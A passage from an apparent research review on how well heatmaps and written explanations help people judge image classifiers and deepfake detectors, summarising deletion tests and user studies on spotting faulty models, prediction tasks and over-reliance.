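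The masks are part of the problem, because editing tools often change pixels outside them. Kuturin and colleagues measured how much the pixels outside the mask changed in all 368 edits they collected.

| Editing tool | Edits | Typical share of the changed area outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 183 | 34.5% |
| Flux | 135 | 1.14% |
| Bria | 50 | 0.19% |

In 37 of the edits, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. The masks are good for Flux and Bria but loose for GPT Image 2, and averaging over the tools would hide this difference. It matters most for small edits, where the combined region map did better than the blob. GPT Image 2 made 78 of the 101 small edits, so that result relies mainly on the least accurate masks.

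Misplacing the heatmap can matter just as much. The detector receives only a square from the middle of each photograph, but an early version of the scoring stretched the map over the whole photograph. Correcting this raised the combined map's precision from 0.398 to 0.489 in tests on the first repaired detector. Some of the masks also extended beyond the square.

### Why passing is not enough

If deleting the regions a heatmap highlights changes the detector's score no more than random noise does, a moderator has no reason to believe that the heatmap shows the cause of the verdict. A heatmap must therefore pass a deletion test before it can be used as evidence. A faithful heatmap can still fail the test if the filler is unsuitable or the detector is unresponsive.

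A map can pass the deletion test without reflecting anything the detector learned about fakes, as attention rollout shows. Kuturin and colleagues built their detector from a ready-made image encoder, which they left unchanged, and a small network on top that learned to tell real from fake. Attention rollout uses only the encoder, so it would draw the same map if the network on top had learned from shuffled labels or learned a different task. It still came third among the 17 maps in this test on both sets of pictures, probably because it marks patches that carry a lot of information for any purpose, and blurring those patches disturbs almost any output.

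Combining the two kinds of test would catch this case, because attention rollout fails any check that changes only the top network. Kuturin and colleagues included a shuffled-label check in their protocol, but ran it on only ten pictures, and it did not work with gradient methods.

Neither kind of test would have exposed the file-format shortcut, because a heatmap cannot identify a cue that covers the whole picture, such as compression. The researchers found the shortcut by converting the files.

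The choice of filler also remains unsettled for this detector. All the reported passes used blur, which favours occlusion because occlusion works by blurring patches. In an earlier run on the first repaired detector, filling the patches with an average colour instead changed the advantage of one region map from −0.755 to +2.359. This change shows how unstable such figures can be when the detector barely responds. It isn't evidence that the map is better than it looked, because neither figure differed reliably from zero and a handful of pictures dominated the second. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the detector they finally chose.

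They also acknowledge that sixty generated pictures are few and that some of the edited photographs share the same background, which makes the intervals narrower than they should be. When they tested how stable the gradient maps were, faint noise in the picture reordered the importance of the pixels almost arbitrarily. They would show moderators a version of the combined region map, but as a way of locating edits, not as an explanation. They ran no study with moderators, so nobody has measured whether the map would help moderators decide.

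## Experiments on whether people can spot a wrong explanation

Someone who can run the detector can catch many unfaithful heatmaps with a deletion test, but a moderator usually has only the image, the detector's verdict and the heatmap. To test what people can notice by looking at these, researchers plant a fault without telling the assessors and see whether they find it. Unlike in a rating study, the assessors' answers can be marked right or wrong.

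### How researchers plant a fault

One way to test this is to train a model on biased pictures. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures that contained no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

This check matters because a network may not use an available shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took pictures that the model did not assign to a certain class, added the shortcut that goes with that class, and measured the share that the model then assigned to it. They called a model faulty if this share was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues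 instead tested their networks on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone, and subtracted one accuracy from the other. Their shortcuts matched the label 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, which is closer to real data than a perfect match.

A backdoor is a shortcut deliberately planted in a network so that a small trigger in a picture changes how the network classifies it. In a similar test, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to pictures of ships after the network has learned to associate that patch with dogs. The network should then classify the ships as dogs, and a faithful heatmap should mark the patch.

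Researchers can also scramble the model's weights, or leave the model alone and swap the map.

| What the researcher does | Is the model sound? | Does the map reflect the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on a shortcut or a trigger | No | Yes, if the heatmap method works |
| Scrambles the weights or the training labels | No | Yes, if the heatmap method works |
| Shows a map from another model, another picture or no model | Yes | No |

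Strictly speaking, an explanation is wrong only when the map has been swapped. In most of the experiments with people, the model is faulty but the map is faithful, so the assessor has to use a correct explanation to find the model's fault. These experiments therefore test a slightly different ability from recognising an unfaithful map.

In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some of the 1,150 participants saw a map of what naturally draws the eye in a picture instead of a real explanation. The map was made without the classifier, and these participants predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no map. They could have ignored the maps if they had recognised them as uninformative.

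*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) instead showed 200 participants heatmaps over pictures with at least two objects, without telling them which object each map was for. Participants learned the answer only after responding, so the label could not shape their judgement.

Some explanations of deepfake detectors' decisions are wrong without an experimenter having to falsify them. In Biswas's tests, Grad-CAM maps were faithful for fakes from SimSwap and BlendFace but not for fakes from PixArt and Wav2Lip. An experimenter could mix the two sets of maps and ask assessors to identify the faithful ones.

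### Selling a faulty dog classifier

For the human part of the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each screen showed pictures of dogs of four breeds, each with the model's label and a heatmap. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

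Participants judged a sound model and four faulty cases. One model was trained on random labels, and another had a scrambled final layer. A third was trained on images that paired each dog breed with its own background, such as Chihuahuas with a blue sky and pugs with a highway. In the fourth case, a sound model had to label breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the random-label model, with median ratings of 1 or 2, and also rejected the scrambled model and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. They did so mainly because the predicted labels were wrong, which people can spot without a heatmap.

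The background model is a better test because the pictures had the same backgrounds as in training, so the labels gave few clues. The table shows the average ratings.

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The paper concludes that people failed to spot defective models using heatmaps. This seems too harsh for two of the three methods, where ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points. Some participants would still have sold the model, but most said the map had not highlighted the part they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly above the sound one. So whether people noticed the fault depended heavily on which type of heatmap they saw.

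No group judged the models without the maps, so it is also hard to say how much the maps contributed. A pug on a highway looks odd with or without a map, and some participants may have become suspicious of the pictures themselves.

### With and without a warning

The 2022 study added the missing control group, which saw only the classifiers' predictions. More importantly, it compared people who were told about possible shortcuts with people who were not. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to these two groups. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and those outside the control group saw one of three kinds of explanation.

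SmoothGrad produces a heatmap. TCAV measures how strongly a concept affects the score for a class. Somebody has to choose the concept in advance and illustrate it with example pictures. Influence functions identify the training pictures that mattered most for a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
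|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower its rating from 4 to 3, and the paper reports both drops as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily release a model that its testers felt neutral about.

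The warning did not help people who had heatmaps, whose median ratings stayed at 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one. Only the combination of a warning and TCAV produced a rating below the midpoint. This makes sense because TCAV can separately score the shortcut that the warning describes. If nobody tests the shortcut, the scores for other concepts do not reveal it.

However, these medians are crude. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one, so a one-point difference is weak evidence.

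### What a perfect reader could have seen

People may have failed because the heatmaps did not show the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tested this without participants, by comparing SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. One shortcut was a visible text tag, such as a hospital's initials on an X-ray, and another was a blurred background. In the table, 1 means the two maps look identical.

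| Task | Tag, model relies on it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

For dog breeds, the heatmaps marked the tag almost as strongly for a model that ignored it as for one that relied on it, so even an assessor who read them perfectly could hardly have told the two models apart. The maps seem to pick up the tag only because it is a sharp, high-contrast object. But they barely showed the blur, even though the model relied on it.

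*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its test is automated, so a good score shows that explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound models, but not that people notice the difference.

### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used mistakes that models make on their own. It ran 19 online studies with 50 people each, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. The studies hid the class names so that participants could not simply check the label.

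The experiments tested four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM adds a heatmap to an ordinary network. BagNet scores small patches of the picture and sums the scores, so its heatmap shows the scores it actually adds up. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches from training pictures, and ProtoTree arranges the matches in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time.

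| Explanation | Believed, prediction right | Believed, prediction wrong | Picked correct class, model right | Picked correct class, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

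Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every case. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what you have just been told. They may well be right, but they compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations. People might also accept a prediction because they expect a classifier to be right most of the time.

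The four-way task makes people weigh rival explanations, which should reduce this bias. With Grad-CAM, participants did well on birds that the model had classified correctly and no better than guessing on the others. When the researchers asked which class the model had chosen, participants answered correctly for 53.6% of the birds it had misclassified. The maps therefore gave them some information about which class the model had chosen, but not about whether that choice was right. A map that faithfully explains a mistake is still a correct explanation, so this is not necessarily a defect of the maps.

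BagNet shows that people can misread even a faithful heatmap. It always predicts the class whose heatmap has the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest of four heatmaps. They did so for 50.4% of its correct bird predictions and 30.0% of its mistakes.

The similarity scores that the prototype model ProtoTree gave to pairs of patches had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's own ratings. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at such fine-grained ratings, and that the study did not show participants the activation values the models use. These objections weaken the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not those for heatmaps.

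Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one.

### Asking directly about faithfulness

People in these studies judged models and predictions. Aziz (2026) asked people to rate faithfulness itself, although for text, in a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland titled *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*. Eight participants judged 100 hate-speech classifications in four versions: the label alone from a classifier called BERT, an explanation written by GPT, a GPT explanation based on BERT's label, and a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores for individual words.

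The correlations between participants' faithfulness ratings and the thesis's measure of true faithfulness were all below 0.03. Participants' trust in the system when the classification was wrong was 96% to 98% of its level when the classification was correct. Adding the SHAP scores raised faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but did not help people tell which explanations were faithful.

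All the GPT explanations earned higher ratings than the bare label, and Aziz concludes that fluent wording strongly influences credibility. That is plausible, but the bare label contains no reasons, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of having any explanation.

A more serious problem is that the study measures true faithfulness by how well an explanation matches the words human annotators marked as the reason for a label. This is what this report calls plausibility, not faithfulness, since BERT may have relied on other words entirely. The near-zero correlations show only that participants' ratings did not follow the annotators' reasons, and with eight raters even that is tentative.

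*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains language models so that the step-by-step reasoning they write before answering scores better on tests of faithfulness. In a manual reading, training for some tests made the reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while training for others changed the text much less. The thesis infers that human-perceived plausibility and these proxies for faithfulness "need not improve together". This inference rests on a qualitative analysis of text, but it fits the image experiments, in which a better explanation does not always look better.

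### Why wrong explanations persuade

Participants' reasons in the 2020 study suggest that people compare a map with the evidence they expect the model to use. For the sound model, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad maps said that the map highlighted the part they expected. For the background model, most said it did not. This check catches shortcuts in unexpected places but misses those in the expected place, as could happen with a face detector that responds to compression in the face. It can also lead people to reject a sound model that uses an unfamiliar cue.

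The model's verdict also influences people's judgments, since participants firmly rejected models with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on the labels because they already knew something about dogs. A moderator using a deepfake detector often cannot tell whether its verdict is right, and so would lack the cue that helped these participants most.

A third possibility is that people judge a map by how it looks. Adebayo and colleagues made gradient maps for pictures of clothes using two networks, one trained on clothes and one trained only on handwritten digits. The two sets of maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. Someone who sees the outline of a shirt in both maps has little reason to suspect that one comes from the wrong network. The raters in the study by Bhusal and colleagues likewise praised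 smooth maps that matched the object.

The evidence for this last account is mixed. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM map located the object. A map's position may matter less when most maps cover the object anyway. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary a map's smoothness and position while keeping the model and prediction the same.

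### Shortcuts that people did catch

The best-known success is the wolf and husky experiment, in which almost all the students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME maps. The snow was easy to see and to separate from the animal. The students also saw several predictions together, including mistakes, so they could notice that the prediction changed with the background. The backgrounds in the dog-breed images were also easy to see, and most people noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the image.

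Adebayo and colleagues add two practical conditions. The assessor has to look at a picture that contains the shortcut, and the map has to explain the class the shortcut points to. Someone who inspects only X-rays without the hospital tag will never see the tag highlighted. Even with both conditions met, no heatmap could have shown the file-format shortcut in the detector for review photographs.

People can also do well when the explanation names the cue. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used classifiers that first score a picture for a set of concepts and then base the label on those scores. A user marks the concepts that should not count, such as "beach" in a bird classifier, and the system retrains without them. Accuracy on the group of pictures where the classifier did worst rose by up to 26%, which is evidence, independent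 of the users' opinions, that the marked concepts had been hurting accuracy.

However, the users' task was easier than judging a heatmap. They only had to know that a beach is irrelevant to a bird's species, and the model's design ensured that the listed concepts were used to predict the label. Results were also strong when a language model did the marking instead.

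## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict or decide

Moderators and fact-checkers want to know when they can rely on the detector, and they have to decide what to do about each picture. They are rarely looking for a fault that somebody planted. Researchers can turn both the question of reliance and the decision about the picture into tasks with a right answer.

In a prediction task, participants study some pictures along with the model's outputs, then predict the model's output for a new picture. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. In a decision task, participants see the model's output and judge the picture itself, for example as real or fake. The right answer is then the truth about the picture.

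Neither task asks for an opinion, so feeling that they understand does not improve participants' scores. In *LayLens*, by contrast, 80% of the 15 users said the tool had made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future. Each user had analysed ten pictures, all of them manipulated, so none could have mistaken a real picture for a fake.

People who do well on the prediction task have learned how the model behaves, but they may still be unable to tell whether a given picture is fake. It may also be possible to get the pictures right in the decision task without having learned anything about the model.

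### Three kinds of measure and no common winner

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared opinions, task performance and mathematical scores in a single experiment. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw heatmaps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps had barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network.

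In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures of one class of object, each with its heatmap. They estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly, then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. At the end they rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers also scored the heatmaps on seven mathematical measures, including deletion and insertion tests and the share of heat inside a box around the object.

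| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the map (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Share of pictures mispredicted | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People's satisfaction and trust were about the same for all three maps. Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups and mispredicted significantly fewer pictures than LIME users. Guided backpropagation scored best on most of the mathematical measures, but people did not do best with it, contrary to what Kares and colleagues had predicted in a registered plan.

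Grad-CAM led by only two or three points, and every group predicted wrongly on more than a third of the pictures. No group worked without a map, so the experiment can't show whether even Grad-CAM helped. Counting first places across the seven measures is also a crude way to pick the best method mathematically, since only three of them concern faithfulness.

The researchers then tested whether the mathematical scores could replace tests with people. Better deletion scores were associated with better estimates in two of the three groups, as was more heat inside the box. But among LIME users, better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates. These associations are uncertain because each group saw only 12 classes, giving 12 average scores per measure, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. One or two unusual classes could therefore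 have produced a significant result. The experiment is stronger evidence that the three kinds of measure can disagree than that any particular score is misleading.

### Predicting the model's output

An older experiment did include a group without heatmaps. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar pictures, six that the network had classified correctly and six that it had not. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels.

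Participants who saw heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction in 14 pictures. The maps did lead people to notice the highlighted features. Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this drew attention away from other properties of the picture that heatmaps usually don't show.

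A prediction task can give misleading results if people also see the heatmap for the new picture. Suppose a method highlights the top half of the picture whenever the model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who notices the pattern can predict the model's output perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. Also, if the model is nearly always right, people can predict its output by naming what they see in the picture.

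Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed their experiment to address both problems. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without explanations. Where participants might know the right label themselves, the model had misclassified half of the pictures. Each person saw only one type of explanation, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from another.

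The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who had trained without them:

Utility = P(person's prediction = model's output, with explanations) / P(person's prediction = model's output, without explanations)

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. In the last round with wolves and huskies, for instance, Grad-CAM users correctly predicted 84.1% of the outputs, compared with 62.9% for people without maps, a ratio of 1.34. The table gives the scores over all three rounds, with an asterisk for each significant improvement. The control map shows which parts of an image naturally draw the eye, regardless of the model.

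| Map | Wolves and huskies (model relies on background) | Two plant families, by leaf | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Whether a heatmap helped depended on the task, and each of the three tasks alone would have led to a different conclusion about heatmaps. Grad-CAM was by far the best for the wolves, where the model relied on snow or grass. The plain gradient map was close to useless on that task but among the best for the leaves. No map helped with the foxes.

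Deletion scores did not predict which maps were useful, and if anything the more faithful maps helped less. Colin and colleagues find this alarming, but the result may partly reflect the deletion test, which depends heavily on the filler. Their explanation for the fox result is that heatmaps show only where the evidence is. If the map marks the ears of both species, the viewer still has to work out what about the ears matters. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Deepfake detection may often pose the same problem, since a real mouth and a well-made fake also look alike.

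Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested people with machine-learning experience on two developer tasks. In the first, participants chose which of two models was better at detecting buses and trains. One model had learned from mislabelled pictures and in effect detected cars. In the second, participants predicted whether a model would change its answer when part of the picture was blurred.

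Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested an "oracle" map, which they drew by simple rules so that its pattern would reveal the answer. Without maps, people were 67.8% accurate at choosing models and 56.9% accurate at predicting the effect of blur. Even with the oracle map available throughout, they were only 75.6% and 68.1% accurate. Neither gain was significant, but the sample was small, with margins of error of around ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

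The participants' descriptions of the models show effects that aren't visible in the scores. With the oracle map, 41.7% mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with 16.7% without maps. But in the blurring task, 83.3% of people without maps noticed that the model never changed its prediction after detecting no bus or train, compared with only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some who missed this pattern developed elaborate theories about streaks of colour or the angle of the vehicle. Im and colleagues suggest that explanations can make people overlook simple patterns.

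### Deciding with the model's help

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested decisions rather than predictions. They showed 320 people a picture with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap, while others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. One of the heatmaps came from a separate model that marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the network's decision.

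The network labeled a third of the test pictures correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The researchers had altered the rest slightly to fool it. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (a map of the pixels that best support the label) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
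| Map made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday objects, similar pictures significantly outperformed Grad-CAM. In one example, the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The heatmap marked the bird, as it would have for a correct label, but the three similar training pictures showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that this bird lacked. Similar pictures let people make this comparison, but they didn't help with the dogs here, because two breeds can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know them.

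The results look different on ordinary pictures in their natural proportions, where the network is usually right. On everyday objects, the network alone, accepting or rejecting its own labels at a fixed confidence level, would have been 80.8% accurate. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the network alone reached 81.1%. People with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse, at 76.5% in the comparison the paper highlights, while people shown similar pictures reached 82.9%. The researchers write that heatmaps "hurt" performance on dogs, but they compare heatmap users both with the network alone and with people who saw only the confidence score. In the second comparison, on the mixed set of pictures in the table, Grad-CAM users did about the same, and Extremal Perturbation was the only heatmap whose users did significantly worse.

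### Heatmaps for deepfakes

*The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making* (Brna, 2025), a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, reports an experiment on deepfakes. The 204 participants, mostly young men and many of them students, judged 60 faces from FaceForensics++ as genuine or fake and rated their confidence. One group had no help, a second saw the detector's estimate of the probability that the face was fake, and a third saw that estimate and a Grad-CAM++ heatmap.

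Brna's two detectors were more than 92% accurate on ordinary test pictures, but he chose the 60 faces so that the detectors would be wrong about half of them. He argued that a nearly perfect detector would leave the person nothing to do. The table gives average accuracy over all faces, then the medians for faces the detector got right and for those it got wrong.

| Group | All faces | Detector right | Detector wrong |
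|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 66.6% | 72% | 60% |
| Score | 64.8% | 78% | 52% |
| Score and heatmap | 65.9% | 78% | 57% |

Overall, the three groups hardly differed. The score helped people when the detector was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out because there were equal numbers of right and wrong cases. Reporting only the first column would have suggested that the detector made no difference.

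Brna concludes that the heatmap protected people from the detector's mistakes, because the score-only group did significantly worse than the group without help and the heatmap group did not. But this compares the heatmap and score-only groups only indirectly. The direct comparison, 57% with the heatmap against 52% with the score alone, was not significant (p = 0.170). On a measure that gave more weight to confident answers, the heatmap group did better, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The heatmap may well have helped a little, and a larger experiment could show whether it did.

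Most participants in the heatmap group said the maps were moderately helpful, slightly helpful or not helpful at all. They also reported relying on the detector more than the score-only group did, although they agreed with it no more often (61.1% vs. 62.5%). If the benefit is real, people did not notice it, so a survey would have missed it. In rating studies, by contrast, people usually praise maps that may not help them.

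A different kind of map might also have had the same effect. The heatmap group took longer than people without help, and a second picture beside every face may just have made them look again. Kuturin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ did no better than random noise at identifying what drove their own detector. Brna's experiment had no group that saw a random or fixed map, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the information in the heatmap and how much from extra attention.

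### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting an output that is right. An explanation that makes people trust the model more will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is wrong.

As a rough illustration using Brna's figures, suppose a detector is right about 92 faces in 100 and people behave as the score-only group did. They would wrongly reject 22% of its correct outputs (about 20 faces) and wrongly accept 48% of its mistakes (about 4). They would be right about 76 faces, compared with 71 without help and 92 if they copied the detector every time. Under-reliance would cause far more errors than over-reliance, even though the experiment was designed to study over-reliance. In practice people would probably follow such a detector more closely, because it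 would give uncertain scores less often than in the cases Brna selected.

The comparison should therefore include the AI on its own, especially as models improve. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares the models with people who had recognised 85.7% of real photographs and 84.7% of generated ones. The models were still less well calibrated than people, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. This matters because someone deciding when to overrule a model needs to know when its answer is uncertain. Detectors also get worse on unfamiliar kinds of fake and on processed files, as *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) notes, so a moderator's detector may be wrong much more often than its benchmark score suggests. Readers can reweight a study's results for a different error rate if it reports them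 separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, rather than as a single average.

Results should also be split by whether the picture was real. *What I See is What I Hear* points out that warnings about manipulation may make people call more authentic clips fake without helping them spot deepfakes. Brna's unaided participants showed a similar bias, recognising a median of 70% of the fakes but only 63% of the genuine faces. A red patch on a heatmap could have the same effect as a warning.

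The clearest figures on over-reliance come from a text task. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people whether an AI had correctly answered questions about a short passage. Half of its answers were wrong. Depending on the group, participants saw words highlighted by a machine, words highlighted by other people, a written explanation or no explanation. They recognized 94.7% of the AI's correct answers as correct, but only 52.0% of its wrong answers as wrong.

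People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (r = −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). Pafla and colleagues see a dilemma here, because a good explanation of a wrong answer can persuade people to accept it. Consistent with this, people found highlights from Integrated Gradients less helpful than human-made ones, but those shown the Integrated Gradients highlights judged 80.8% of the answers correctly, compared with 71.9% for those shown the human-made ones.

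This evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, and people who saw no explanation did about as well as the best groups. The steep fall on wrong answers includes people who saw no explanation, so much of the over-reliance may come from seeing an answer at all. The correlations could also run the other way, since someone who spots several mistakes has good reason to trust the AI less. Being suspicious also helps when half the answers are wrong. The experiment is a reason to worry about persuasive explanations, but it doesn't show that they lowered anyone's accuracy.

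Small samples are a problem throughout this research. Pafla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant effect from adding explanations to AI assistance, and they note that such effects can be as small as 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. Brna had fewer than 70 people in each of the two groups that received help, enough to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation.

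Some results for deepfakes are more encouraging. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI predictions or explanations helped people detect deepfakes more accurately. Whether researchers can attribute such a gain to the explanations depends on what the comparison group saw. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged the same videos twice with corrective feedback, and their accuracy on one set rose from 63.3% to 68.0% without any explanations. If the researchers had added heatmaps in the second round, they could have mistakenly attributed this improvement to the heatmaps.

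### Is task performance the best measure?

There is a good case for judging explanations by what people can do with them. Colin and colleagues point out that liking a misleading map doesn't help a person on a prediction task. The score also doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what the model ought to look at. How closely a heatmap matches the object's position is a poor substitute, since in the experiment by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen it had a correlation of at most 0.22 with how often people judged a label correctly. *HIVE* also measured what people could do with explanations, and found that they accepted wrong predictions, which a satisfaction survey would not have revealed.

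But better decisions are not evidence that a map is faithful. On ordinary pictures of everyday objects, people with any of the three heatmaps were about six to eight points more accurate than the network alone. One of the three was the map made without the network, so it contained no information about why the network chose its label. It must have helped in some other way, perhaps by directing people's attention to the object. It also made people more likely to reject labels, which raises accuracy whenever the network is wrong.

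The same could happen with deepfakes. In the invented case of the politician's edited mouth, moderators who saw the separate module's map would look at the mouth, notice something wrong and correctly call the picture fake. The module would do well in a decision experiment. That result would fairly measure how well it helps people find edits, but its map does not show that the detector relies on compression.

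A prediction task is harder to pass in this way, because participants have to anticipate the model's mistakes as well as its successes. The control map in Colin and colleagues' experiment gave people almost no help on any of the three tasks. But a map that doesn't depend on the model can still succeed by luck. If a network relies on the animal, any map that outlines the animal will show people the right cue.

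The opposite error is also possible, because a faithful map can leave performance unchanged. People may be unable to interpret the map, they may already get what they need from the detector's score, or the cue may be invisible. The map of the studio wall, for example, would matter mainly to whoever decides whether to deploy the detector, but participants in an experiment with single pictures never make that decision.

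## Human judgement of explanations written in words

A heatmap marks a place without identifying what is wrong there. Many recent detectors instead give a reason in a sentence, for example that a crane casts no shadow or that a person's irises are uneven. A moderator can check this more easily than a heatmap, by looking for the shadow in the picture. It is much harder to find out whether the missing shadow influenced the detector's verdict.

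### Where the sentences come from

Most of these systems use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer word by word. In *FORGE*, Kundu, Jia and colleagues (2025) built one that handles both altered faces and fully generated scenes. For every patch of the picture, its language model receives output from two image encoders, one trained to match pictures with captions and the other trained on fine local detail. They trained the system on reference answers to questions such as whether a person's eyebrows look real. Training minimises the average of −log P(word) over the words of the reference answer, so it rewards the model for writing what the reference contains, regardless of which parts of the picture led it to answer "fake".

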